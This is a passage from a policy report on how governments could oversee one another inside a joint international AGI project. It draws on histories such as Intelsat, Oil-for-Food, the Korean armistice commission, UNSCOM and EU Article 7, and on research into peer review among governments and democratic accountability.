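The other members' best leverage was a promise the United States had made in 1964. To get favourable terms quickly, it had agreed that the arrangement would be temporary and that it would call a conference to negotiate a permanent one. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink in the meantime. The Europeans had bargained as a bloc from the start, and when talks opened in Washington in 1969, members could hold the United States to its commitment. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that broke the stalemate.

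The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. It also let members set up separate regional systems under certain conditions.

European governments had less success with the threat of a rival network. They considered making one before 1964 but knew they lacked the technology. Later, France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie and needed an American rocket to launch it. Washington agreed to provide one only if they did not use the satellite commercially. This gave Europe a strong reason to develop its own rocket, Ariane, but that took until 1979.

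Intelsat is the best example here of partners reducing a dominant member's power from inside. They needed no scandal or leak, because the founding agreement had already scheduled a renegotiation. But it took nine years to change the votes and fifteen to change the management. The American armed forces also had their own satellites, so Washington gave up little of military importance. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

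### Oil-for-Food

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions on it. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil as long as the money went into a UN account and paid mainly for food, medicine and other civilian goods. A committee with the same 15 members as the Security Council supervised the trade. Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers, and used that freedom to extract secret payments from them.

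The former American central banker Paul Volcker led the later inquiry. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) estimated Iraq's illicit income during the programme at $10.2 billion. Surcharges on oil brought in $229 million and kickbacks from suppliers of goods about $1.6 billion. Smuggling outside the programme brought in the other $8.4 billion.

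The committee took decisions by consensus, and the effects of this rule varied widely with the type of decision. A contract for goods went ahead unless a member objected within a set time, so any government could put it on hold without persuading the others. The United States and Britain put several thousand contracts on hold because they suspected the goods had military as well as civilian uses.

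They could have stopped overpriced contracts in the same way, but almost never did. A supplier that had to pay Iraq a kickback usually added it to the price. In 2001 and 2002, UN customs experts told the committee that at least 70 contracts looked too expensive, including one for computers at about twice the market price. Members held only one of the 70 because of its price. UN staff had by then approved at least 28 of them without the committee, under new rules, but members could still have acted on most of the rest.

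In April 2001 Britain sent the UN office that ran the programme a list of 15 contracts with suspicious payment terms. Fourteen won approval anyway. Suppliers fulfilled 11 of them, and Iraq had demanded kickbacks on at least 10. Britain did not send the list to the whole committee because, an official told the inquiry, it would have been "yet another agenda item in limbo".

Members' motives explain much of this. Britain thought it politically impossible to sustain holds based on price alone, because other members were already attacking it for blocking civilian goods. The Independent Inquiry Committee points out that the result was perverse, because by concentrating on goods that might have military uses, members let Iraq collect cash that it could have spent on more dangerous smuggled weapons.

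Other governments had reasons not to investigate. CBS News reported, when the inquiry's final report came out, that Iraq favoured companies from France, Russia and China because it thought their governments were more willing to lift the sanctions. Russian companies bought the most oil, and when the committee heard that Iraq was charging them illegally, Russia said there was no proof. Further investigation needed everyone's agreement, so the lack of proof became a reason not to investigate. An American official said "we cancelled each other out", describing the stalemate between those who wanted to tighten the sanctions and those who wanted to loosen them.

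The same rivalry left posts unfilled in the office that checked oil sales. The rules called for at least four independent experts, and two of them had to approve each contract. By June 1999 three had resigned, leaving only a Russian. China believed it had been promised the next post. The United States disagreed, and American officials also distrusted a team made up of Russian, French and Chinese experts. Members finally agreed to let the secretary-general choose, and to exclude candidates from the Council's five permanent members. The posts stayed empty until August 2000, when he appointed a Dutch and a Danish expert.

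The rival governments came closest to collusion over smuggling. They needed no formal bargain, because each side had smuggling it preferred to ignore. The United States tolerated Iraq's illegal oil trade with Jordan and Turkey, both friendly to Washington, while Russia and France resisted action over Syria. When Syria reopened an oil pipeline from Iraq in 2000, the committee could not even agree to send Syria a letter of inquiry. In 2002 Syria joined the Security Council and therefore the committee, where it could veto any investigation of itself. Iraq earned about $3.4 billion from Jordan during the programme and $3.1 billion from Syria.

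The United States and Britain did find one effective remedy for the oil surcharges. Iraq had been selling oil below the market price, which left buyers enough profit to pay it a secret surcharge. From October 2001 the two governments withheld their approval of the official price until tankers had loaded, when they could see what the oil was worth. Buyers could no longer count on the discount, so they had less reason to pay the surcharge. China and Russia objected but could not stop them, because setting a price also required consensus. Iraq abandoned the surcharges in September 2002.

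Reporters had written about kickbacks as early as 1997, so the committee's members had warnings. These diplomats from rival governments had the power to stop contracts, but they spent years debating whether the evidence was good enough. The full scale of the payments emerged only after the 2003 invasion, when investigators could read the Iraqi ministries' records.

### The commissions in Korea and Vietnam

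The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or better weapons. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was supposed to check that they complied. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each side's nominees had two of the four votes and supplied half the officers on every inspection team, so neither could outvote the other.

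*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how little the teams saw in the North. At the railway town of Manpo, inspectors checked about four trains a week and always found exactly what the North Koreans had declared. The inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not examine original documents. At another station, the head of the Swedish delegation found a large number of boxes of apples.

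In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, where it believed North Korea had brought in jet fighters hidden in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When the team arrived it found aircraft but no containers, and the base commander refused to show the flight records that might have revealed when the planes came. The four members could not agree on a report.

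Czech archives have since shown why. Smetánka (2018), in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, found records of about 50 secret meetings at which Chinese officers told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates what line to take. There were about 100 such meetings in the commission's first year. Before the Uiju inspection, a Chinese officer told them, "We need to gain time." Afterwards, the Czechoslovak delegate complained that the hosts had done too little in the 46 hours they had to clear the airfield.

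In any inspectorate that relies on national delegates, the delegates may be taking orders from the government under inspection or from its ally, and the project's director cannot dismiss them. In Korea, each side had equal numbers, so the inspected party always had enough votes to protect itself.

Sweden and Switzerland's warning in April 1954 that they might withdraw achieved more than the votes had. At the next secret meeting, the Chinese officer told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates to stop obstructing inspections. In August China's premier, Zhou Enlai, urged them to keep the commission busy and its Swiss and Swedish members content, so that the Americans would be blamed if it collapsed. Smetánka regards this as a change of tactics, but it still shows that China valued the commission's reputation enough to make concessions.

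The South was more open at first, but from April 1954 it too stopped showing inspectors original documents. In 1956 the United Nations Command ended inspections in the South without North Korea's consent, and the commission then withdrew its teams from both sides. A year later the Command suspended the limit on new weapons, which allowed the United States to bring nuclear arms into the South. Jonsson still credits the commission with helping to keep the peace, but it could not stop either side from rearming.

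The 1954 Geneva agreements created a commission for Vietnam made up of Canada, Poland and India, with India as chair. India could therefore break a tie between the two camps. According to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control*, teams were supposed to report unanimously, but members could submit minority reports.

Requiring unanimity in the field cancelled much of the benefit of having a third member. Fixed teams could do nothing until all their members agreed, which usually happened only after an embarrassing incident was over, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*. The teams never found anything, which suited both North and South Vietnam because both were importing weapons.

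At the top, however, Canada and India could outvote Poland. In June 1962 the commission published a special report that criticised the North for sending arms and men south, and the South for its military ties to the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Poland dissented and India issued a rebuttal. India, as the neutral member, made a public finding possible, but the commission could not enforce it, and the war grew.

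### Khrushchev's three-headed leadership

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed running the United Nations on similar lines. Three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries, would replace the secretary-general and act only by agreement.

Khrushchev was angry about the UN operation in the Congo. Troops had started to arrive in July, only about a day after the Security Council authorised them, because the secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, could organise the operation without further negotiation. In September, during a struggle between the Congo's president and its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, the senior UN official in the capital closed the airports and the radio station. This hurt Lumumba, who had Soviet support, far more than it hurt the president.

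Moscow had a real grievance, since one official's quick decision had favoured one side. A Soviet member of a three-person leadership could have prevented that decision, but could also have delayed the troops in July. Most newly independent countries did not support the plan for three leaders, and after Hammarskjöld died in 1961 the Soviet Union accepted a single successor, U Thant.

Soviet negotiators also wanted three administrators, acting unanimously, to run inspections under a treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States and Britain rejected this in 1961 because a country suspected of cheating could have relied on its own bloc's administrator to stop the inspection.

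### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, had far more power than the commissions in Korea and Vietnam. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had a single executive chairman, who could order an inspection without asking each member of the Council. Iraq had to give inspectors access to any site, and sanctions would continue until it had disarmed.

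Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and supplied intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. With this help, UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also traced large imports of the material used to grow bacteria, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

But the governments that helped UNSCOM had their own uses for what it learned. Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, so from 1996 inspectors secretly intercepted its security services' communications. Those services also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to remove. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used the operation to collect intelligence for itself. The *Washington Post* added in March that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling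 the organisation. American officials maintained that their help was meant to support disarmament.

For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to obstruct them, and now the accusation was at least partly true. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq refused to let them return. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. The new commission had no inspectors in Iraq until November 2002, so the intelligence available before the 2003 war was much poorer.

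UNSCOM is therefore evidence for both sides. It found more than any of the other bodies because rival services gave it technology and secret information, but it lost its access partly because one of those services used it as cover. The temptation to misuse inspections would be greater in a joint AI project, since an inspector who examined a model for signs of abuse might also learn how to build a better one.

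### Hungary, Poland and Article 7

The European Union lets governments judge whether other members are abusing their own citizens, a kind of abuse that foreign governments have least reason to care about. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, four-fifths of the member states can declare a clear risk that one of them will seriously breach values such as democracy and the rule of law. Before that member's voting rights can be suspended, all the other national leaders must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists.

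The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017 over political control of its courts. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018 over its courts, media and treatment of minorities, among other concerns. The accused country has no vote on its own case, but the two governments could still protect each other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promised to veto sanctions against Poland, and Poland promised to do the same for Hungary.

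The vetoes held by Hungary and Poland are only part of the explanation. Since Britain left the EU, declaring a clear risk has required 21 of the other 26 governments, so the two could not have blocked that step alone. Yet between 2018 and 2025 ministers held repeated hearings on Hungary without voting. They had plenty of information from judges, journalists and the EU's own reports. But they needed Hungary's agreement on other matters, such as sanctions on Russia, and some may have worried about setting a precedent that could be used against them.

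Penalties that did not need unanimity worked better. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its judges. In December 2022 member governments used a new rule to suspend about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary. This took a qualified majority, which is normally 55% of the countries with 65% of the population.

Even then, Hungary could bargain with its other vetoes. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion of separately frozen money the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms. Many members of the European Parliament suspected a deal, and Parliament took the Commission to court.

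Polish voters had replaced their government in October 2023, and the Commission closed the case against Poland in May 2024. Hungary had already found another protector in Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who said in January 2024 that he would not let the EU punish Hungary.

### Restraint, paralysis and collusion

The table rates each body on what its overseers knew, whether they wanted to act and what penalty they could impose. The ratings are rough judgements.

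| Body | Information | Motive | Sanction | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Good | Strong, mostly commercial | Moderate, through renegotiation | Slow restraint |
| Oil-for-Food committee | Fair | Strong on weapons, weak on corruption | Strong over contracts, weak over smuggling | Restraint on weapons, collusion on smuggling |
| Korea and Vietnam commissions | Poor | Divided between the camps | Almost none | Paralysis |
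| UNSCOM | Very good | Strong, but mixed with spying | Strong until the Council split | Restraint, then collapse |
| Article 7 | Good | Weak | Strong on paper | Paralysis and mutual protection |

Restraint was most likely when a government could act without persuading its rivals. One objection could put a contract for Iraq on hold, and the chairman of UNSCOM could send inspectors without a vote. Intelsat's smaller members had to bargain together, but the United States had already promised to negotiate with them.

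Investigations stalled when they needed the agreement of the suspect or its allies. This happened to the inspection teams in Korea, and to the Oil-for-Food committee once Syria joined it. Adding a neutral member helped in Vietnam, but only at the level where a majority could decide. These cases suggest that any member of a joint AI project should be able to start an inspection on its own, and that only penalties should need the approval of a larger group.

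That rule would not prevent collusion, which in these cases seldom required the secret payments described in formal models. The United States had Jordan and Turkey to protect, Russia and France had Syria, and Hungary and Poland had each other. Rival governments left these arrangements alone because exposing the other side's abuse would have drawn attention to their own. A treaty could bar every government under investigation from voting on the others. But a government could then start a case against a critic to remove the critic's vote, so someone independent would have to decide which cases were serious.

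Five histories cannot show how much each condition mattered. Intelsat's members were allies, so their goodwill may have mattered as much as their rules. The Oil-for-Food committee is stronger evidence because it produced opposite results with the same members. The United States and Britain used their power to block goods with possible military uses but rarely used it against kickbacks, which suggests that access and a veto achieve little when the overseer does not care about the abuse.

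### Deadlock as a safeguard

Deadlock can prevent abuse if a project's models stay locked until the members agree to release them. The holds on Iraqi contracts worked like this, and so did the American and British refusal to approve oil prices in advance. Neither government had to prove an abuse to the committee, because no contract or price could go through without its consent.

In Korea deadlock had the opposite effect. North Korea did not need the commission's permission to bring in aircraft, so every delayed inspection helped it. Deadlock over surcharges and smuggling helped Iraq for the same reason. In an AI project, deadlock would keep a locked model locked, just as it held up contracts awaiting approval. But it would help a lead state that was secretly running a copy, as it helped North Korea at the Uiju airfield.

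Blocking also does harm when the danger is delay. In December 2000 the committee rejected Iraq's artificially low oil prices, and exports stopped for 12 days. Many buyers then stayed away because of the surcharges and the uncertainty, and over three months the programme lost more than $2 billion in expected revenue for civilian goods. By 2002 holds covered more than $5 billion of goods, many of them for electricity, water and other basic services. An AI project that needed its models to stop a cyberattack might have only hours to act.

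Powerful governments also tend to act on their own when an organisation is deadlocked. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 without new authorisation from a divided Security Council. If the lead state could run the model by itself, a deadlocked board would restrain the smaller members much more than it restrained the lead state.

A compromise could follow Intelsat's 60-day rule, though the period would have to be far shorter. Any member could pause a project immediately, but the pause would lapse after a few days unless enough others supported it. That would leave time to examine a suspicious request without giving any one government a permanent veto. This process would still be too slow for some attacks, so members would need to agree in advance on a few defensive actions.

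### How far the comparison goes

Only Intelsat built an advanced technology, and its satellites could not make one member independent of the rest, because a satellite was of little use without ground stations in other countries. But a government with the weights of a powerful AI model and enough chips could run the model at home. Intelsat could also safely share its technical data with every member, while sharing the equivalent data about an AI model might give each member the means to abuse it.

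Forethought points out that the United States would also need its partners' chips and chipmaking machines, whereas in 1964 it did not depend on its partners' technology in this way. The Netherlands would therefore have more bargaining power than any European government had over Intelsat, at least until the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

The other bodies mostly supervised somebody else. UNSCOM inspected a defeated country under sanctions, and the Security Council could hardly impose the same terms on the United States or China. The Korean commission is closer to an AI project in that armed hosts controlled what inspectors could see. Article 7 is also closer in that members had to judge one of their own, but EU governments share a court and a budget, which an AI project might lack.

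The higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. Governments that ignored kickbacks might watch closely for a system that could threaten their independence. But a lead state that expected decisive power would have much more reason to cheat, and could offer its partners far more than cheap oil for their silence.

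## Statistical studies and survey experiments

Larger samples can help show how often governments restrain one another and how often they ignore wrongdoing, which a handful of case histories cannot. Researchers have counted how often governments criticise each other's human rights abuses, compared how well international organisations perform, and tracked which of these organisations let outsiders examine their work.

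### Governments reviewing each other

In the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, governments examine the human rights record of every UN member in turn. Any member can make recommendations, and the country under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. Campaigners may submit information but cannot make recommendations.

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the UN's Universal Periodic Review. They scored each one from 1 to 3 by how much it demanded. Countries accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, which offered praise or asked for almost nothing, 84% of those that made a general request, and 56% of those that asked them to change their behaviour.

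Terman and Voeten measured how close two governments were by their votes in the UN General Assembly, alliances, arms sales and aid. Their models account for each country's general tendency to give or accept criticism. The estimates for acceptance also control for the subject of a recommendation and how demanding it was.

| Reviewer's relationship with the country under review | Severity of its criticism, on the three-point scale | Chance that the country accepts |
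|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer in UN votes | 0.13 lower | 6 points higher |
| Military ally | 0.04 lower | No clear difference |
| Sells it arms | No clear difference | 5 points higher |
| Buys arms from it | About 0.08 lower, a weak result | Not estimated |

Rivals therefore criticise more harshly, and countries take criticism from friends more seriously. Terman and Voeten argue that this is because a government expects its enemies to attack it and can dismiss their criticism as hostility. A friend who criticises it risks a useful relationship, so the criticism is probably sincere, and ignoring it could harm the government.

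Among the most demanding recommendations, the advantage of being one standard deviation closer rises to 8 percentage points. If the average acceptance rate is 56%, countries would accept about 64% of recommendations from a government one standard deviation closer than average, and about 48% from a government one standard deviation more distant. The gap is substantial, but countries still accept nearly half of the recommendations they receive from fairly distant governments.

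Part of the gap may exist because governments ask their friends for easier things. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), by Terman and Joshua Byun, found that governments in the same review tend to confront adversaries over sensitive issues that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. Terman and Voeten sorted recommendations into only eight subjects and three levels of severity, so a friend's request and a rival's could fall into the same category even if the rival's was much harder to accept.

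This choice of subjects makes rivals somewhat useful as overseers, because friendly governments tend not to raise the abuses a ruler most needs to commit, such as jailing opponents. In Tunisia's 2008 review, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their president, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke used their time to congratulate the country. Japan, a donor, called Tunisia a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

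Governments do sometimes criticise their allies. Terman and Voeten found that 1,454 of the most severe recommendations, roughly 9%, came from military allies. They also found no sign that governments go easier on others in years when they are reviewed themselves. That is mildly reassuring about collusion, but every government knows its turn will come, so favours could be returned in later years. Diplomats do trade favours elsewhere in the system. Leaked documents showed that Britain and Saudi Arabia had exchanged votes so that both could win seats on the UN Human Rights Council.

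### From criticism to changed conduct

Accepting a recommendation is easier for a government than carrying it out. UPR Info, the non-profit organisation that collected the data, calculated that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted, against 19% of those they did not. Governments may simply accept what they already plan to do, so the difference does not prove that acceptance leads to action.

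Even if acceptance does lead to action, the gap between friends and rivals is smaller for action than for acceptance. If UPR Info's two rates applied to the most demanding recommendations, whoever makes them, governments would carry out about 38% of the friend's demands in the earlier example and 33% of the rival's. This estimate is rough because demanding recommendations are probably harder to carry out than average. Terman and Voeten did not measure whether human rights improved.

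Criticism from a rival can also make things worse. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that adversaries readily condemn abuses but often provoke a counterproductive response, while allies are the most effective critics but can be reluctant to impose meaningful sanctions. In a joint AI project, a Chinese accusation might lead American politicians to defend a programme they would otherwise have questioned. Canada would be less likely to make the same accusation, but American politicians would find it harder to dismiss.

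Rivals and allies could therefore be useful at different stages. A rival might look hardest for an abuse, then pass the evidence to one of the culprit's allies, which would have a better chance of getting the abuse stopped. This would work only if the ally could check the evidence for itself.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to AI. First, the periodic review hardly tests detection, because its recommendations rarely reveal abuses that nobody knew about. Second, the rivals in it usually have little to withdraw. Countries were more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers, which suggests that leverage matters as well as friendship. A rival inside a joint project might control computing power, staff or votes that the other members needed, which would make it harder to ignore than a hostile speaker in Geneva.

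### Performance and independence from members

Close supervision by governments could also damage an organisation. Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) that governments are usually a bigger problem than international officials. Governments agree on common goals when they create an organisation, but afterwards each has an incentive to use it for national ends. Many other scholars have worried more about officials, who they fear will pursue their own interests unless governments control them tightly.

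Lall tested this on 53 organisations, using performance ratings by the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments. The ratings covered whether an organisation achieved its goals, spent money well and responded to those with a stake in its work. The five governments broadly agreed, which makes it less likely that each was just rewarding organisations that served its own interests.

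Lall then scored each organisation's independence out of six. An organisation gained points if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda, if members decided by majority vote, and if it had income from sources other than governments. Lall based one version of the score on formal rules and another mainly on a survey of the organisations' heads, who described what happened in practice.

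Independence in practice was associated with better ratings in five of the six statistical models. In the model that averaged all the ratings, each extra point of independence was associated with a rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence on paper had no clear relationship with performance in any of the six. The two independence scores were only weakly correlated (0.35).

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) operates differently in practice than its formal rules suggest. Its constitution lets the director-general propose policies and members decide most questions by majority vote, but committees of government delegates make the main proposals, and members almost always decide by consensus. Western food producers, especially the United States, blocked plans for a global food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. The World Food Programme has a similar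 mandate and membership, yet it ranked among the best performers while the FAO ranked among the worst.

The sample of 53 organisations is small, and more than three-quarters of them work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid. Governments may also give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. Lall tried to rule this out by using the technical complexity of an organisation's work to predict its independence, and got similar results. That method assumes that technical complexity affects performance only through independence, which nobody can verify, and Lall advises caution about it.

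A more basic problem for this comparison is that good performance is different from restraint. The World Food Programme does more good when governments leave it alone because its job is to deliver food. An AI project could meet its technical goals efficiently and still help one member spy on another. Lall's index also gives no points for decisions by unanimity, but a joint AI project may need several members to be able to block a dangerous decision.

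Still, the result is a warning about how members supervise. None of Lall's six measures covers whether governments can audit an organisation. A project could therefore let its scientists plan research and set budgets without political interference, while members kept strong rights to inspect the work and veto the release of models. The weak relationship between formal rules and practice is more troubling. If governments bent the FAO's rules to protect food exports, they would have a much stronger reason to bend the rules of an AI project.

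Some of this bending could improve oversight. Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, used archives to examine how governments watched each other inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. When a senior official seemed biased towards one country, a deputy with the opposite bias regularly worked alongside them. Smaller states, which lacked the resources to place people everywhere, might rely on existing oversight procedures to learn what their partners were doing.

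Kleine thinks such arrangements can prevent a race in which each government tries to gain more influence because it suspects the others of having secret influence. But Kleine also describes "national fiefdoms", in which governments tolerate each other's special influence over the areas each values most. Kleine presents the article as a test of whether the theory is plausible, so it does not show how often governments monitor each other rather than tolerate each other's influence. A joint AI project could copy the monitoring by pairing an American head of security with, say, a Japanese or Chinese deputy who had access to the same records.

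### Which organisations accept scrutiny

Member states might be more likely to demand audits and inspections if they were used to them at home. Grigorescu (2010), in *The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations*, tested this and other explanations on more than 70 organisations. Democratic norms helped to explain which organisations had offices and policies for overseeing their staff, as did the difficulty governments have in controlling officials to whom they delegate work. Organisations also copied one another, which helped to explain when each adopted its mechanisms.

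This gives some support to Forethought's preference for democratic founders. However, *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* found that an oversight office can exist without doing much.

Pressure for scrutiny often comes from outside governments. In *Making Global Governance Accountable*, Lall scored 52 institutions from 1960 to 2018 on their mechanisms for disclosure, evaluation, complaints from people they had harmed, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation by outsiders. Institutions tended to strengthen these mechanisms when more international campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations worked in their field.

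Lall compared each institution with itself over time, so lasting differences between institutions, such as a bank and a health agency, cannot explain the result. Lall also controlled for how democratic the members were on average. About half of the relationship came from organisations with headquarters in an institution's five largest member economies. The relationship was stronger where governments found the institution's work hard to monitor, because they had more to gain from outside scrutiny.

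After a scandal over its support for a destructive dam on India's Narmada River, the World Bank, for example, created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people its projects had harmed. Disclosure rules and complaint procedures then spread widely among development banks. The World Trade Organization worked in a field with far fewer campaign groups, and governments could easily observe its work. It adopted only a limited disclosure policy and no complaints procedure.

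These results have conflicting implications for a joint AI project. Governments would find frontier AI research very hard to monitor, so they should welcome help. But campaigners could use a scandal only if they learned about it, and secrecy would make that difficult. The location of the powerful members would also matter, because independent groups could lobby Washington or Tokyo much more freely than Beijing.

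An AI project could also earn all five points on Lall's disclosure score and still withhold almost everything about its most powerful models. An institution earns points for having a disclosure policy, presuming that it will publish information unless there is a compelling reason not to, defining which information is sensitive, setting deadlines and allowing appeals.

### What the public accepts

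Citizens might be willing to give up direct control if they thought an international body was fair and effective. In 2019 the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published a survey experiment on this in four countries. They varied their descriptions of international organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate, then asked people how much confidence they had in them. Descriptions of good procedures and of good results both raised confidence. A larger number of these qualities affected confidence in economic organisations than in security or climate ones.

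In a later experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries, Dellmuth and Tallberg tested messages about five organisations, including the UN and the International Monetary Fund. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise.

People in a survey experiment respond to the description in front of them. In an open organisation, that should give campaigners considerable influence. But governments would control most of the information about a secret AI project, so citizens' opinions would depend heavily on what their leaders chose to tell them, and they would have no way to check whether it was true.

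Neither experiment tested whether people would accept sharing control with a rival country. If China were a member, Americans might care more about that than about the details of the voting rules.

Polls suggest broad support for international action on AI regulation, but their wording leaves unclear what kind of action people want. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, roughly three-quarters wanted international laws and regulation for AI. "International laws" could mean shared safety standards for private companies, a ban on some systems or a project that governments own together, and someone could support the standards but strongly oppose the project.

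A more useful question would present the real choice by asking whether people would rather have a secret AI project supervised by their own legislators, who could not tell the public what they learned, or by a board that included foreign governments. It could then ask whether the answer would change if the board included China, or if the other governments could stop the respondents' country from using the system in an emergency.

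Even overwhelming support would not make the project accountable to the public. People can approve of an organisation without being able to inspect its records, dismiss its director or take it to court. Approval could weaken oversight, since politicians have less reason to question a popular project.

### Comparison with the case histories

The statistical studies and the histories both show that governments are selective about their targets. Governments in the periodic review spare their friends, much as members of the Oil-for-Food committee overlooked smuggling that benefited their own friends. The finding that friends are more persuasive also fits the American cases, in which Germany's complaints about surveillance had more effect than anything a rival said.

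The periodic review and the Oil-for-Food committee differ more in what a rival can achieve. In the review, a rival has to persuade its target, whereas a single member of the committee could hold up a contract. If each member of an AI project could block the release of a model, its influence would depend much less on whether the lead state respected its opinion. The periodic review therefore probably understates what rivals could do with formal powers, although it may be a fair guide to how a lead state would respond to their complaints.

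Lall's work on performance likewise fits the history of the UN Special Commission in Iraq, which achieved a great deal under an independent chairman but suffered from relying on governments for staff and intelligence. Lall's index counts sources of money but not sources of staff or intelligence, which could matter more in an AI project.

None of these studies covered an organisation with a technology that could make one member much more powerful than the rest. A government loses little by rejecting a recommendation in Geneva, and nobody could use the World Food Programme to take control of another country. The stakes of an AI project would be much higher, and the estimates cannot show whether higher stakes would do more to make rivals watchful or the lead state deceitful.

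The studies also depend on public records, and publicity may have shaped the behaviour they measured. Terman and Voeten suggest that governments sometimes criticise a friendly state because outraged voters at home demand it. An ally could complain in private without embarrassing its partner, which might make it franker. But if its voters never learned of the abuse, they could not push it to complain.

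## What voters, courts and the press lose

Secrecy would keep voters uninformed about a national project as well as a joint one. The projects would differ more in what voters, judges and journalists could do once some of the facts were public.

### Voters and the chain of delegation

Suppose a Dutch voter disliked what the director of a joint project was doing with its models. The voter could back an opposition party, which might bring down the cabinet. A new cabinet could instruct the Dutch delegate to ask the governing board to dismiss the director. The Netherlands would probably lose at this last step, because under Forethought's plan the eight smaller founders share 15% of the equity, or about 2% each if they divide it equally.

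In almost every international organisation, governments, rather than voters, can remove the head. Grant and Keohane left elections out of their list of accountability mechanisms because they did not consider elections relevant to present global institutions. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* likewise finds that only member states and bodies made up of them have formal supervisory authority.

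In April 2002, the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, two years after they had unanimously reappointed him. Forty-eight countries voted for dismissal, seven voted against and 43 abstained, but no electorate had any formal part in the decision. The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty against chemical weapons, which might have complicated the case for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation.

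Fewer steps separate voters from the director of a national project than from the director of an international one. Americans elect a president, who can have the director dismissed within a day. But they vote for a president only once every four years, on every issue at once, and they would be voting without the facts about the project. In November 1944, they re-elected Franklin Roosevelt without knowing that the Manhattan Project existed.

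American voters might lose fairly little under Forethought's plan. If dismissing the director were an ordinary decision, a new president could do it with America's majority of the votes alone. Ending the arrangement would be harder, because a president can cancel a national programme by order but might need other governments' votes to change a treaty.

Voters in the other member countries would gain some influence. They have no vote over an American national project, however much it affects them, so even 2% of the votes on a board would be an improvement. They could also blame their own ministers for what the project did. But each American would have roughly four times the weight of the average citizen of the other eight founding countries, because the United States would hold 52% of the equity with about 340 million people, while the other eight would hold 15% with about 420 million.

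Members without free elections would give board seats to governments that do not answer to voters. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist's contribution to the debate over democracy in international organisations, points out that their members are "usually not all democracies". If China bought the 23% of equity that Forethought leaves open to buyers, nearly a quarter of the votes could belong to leaders whom voters cannot replace. A Chinese delegate might watch the United States very closely, but would convey Beijing's judgement rather than that of Chinese voters.

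### The dispute over democracy

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy".

*Can International Organisations Be Democratic?*, a later article that disputes this conclusion, sets out Dahl's reasons. Citizens delegate to states and states delegate to international officials, so citizens lose control of the final decisions. Countries also differ so much in size that any way of allocating representatives would treat some people unequally. Finally, global policies help some countries and hurt others, and people accept such losses more readily when they share a political culture with the winners.

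The article replies that Dahl's concept of polyarchy sets a lower standard. Polyarchy is his name for the imperfect democracy that large countries have, in which people choose their leaders in free elections and can get information that the government does not control. Popular control is weak and representation unequal inside countries too, so the article argues that international bodies can also be polyarchies. Its main example is the UN General Assembly, which gives every country an equal say and involves campaigners and other outsiders in its work. Forethought's project would not give every country an equal say or involve such outsiders.

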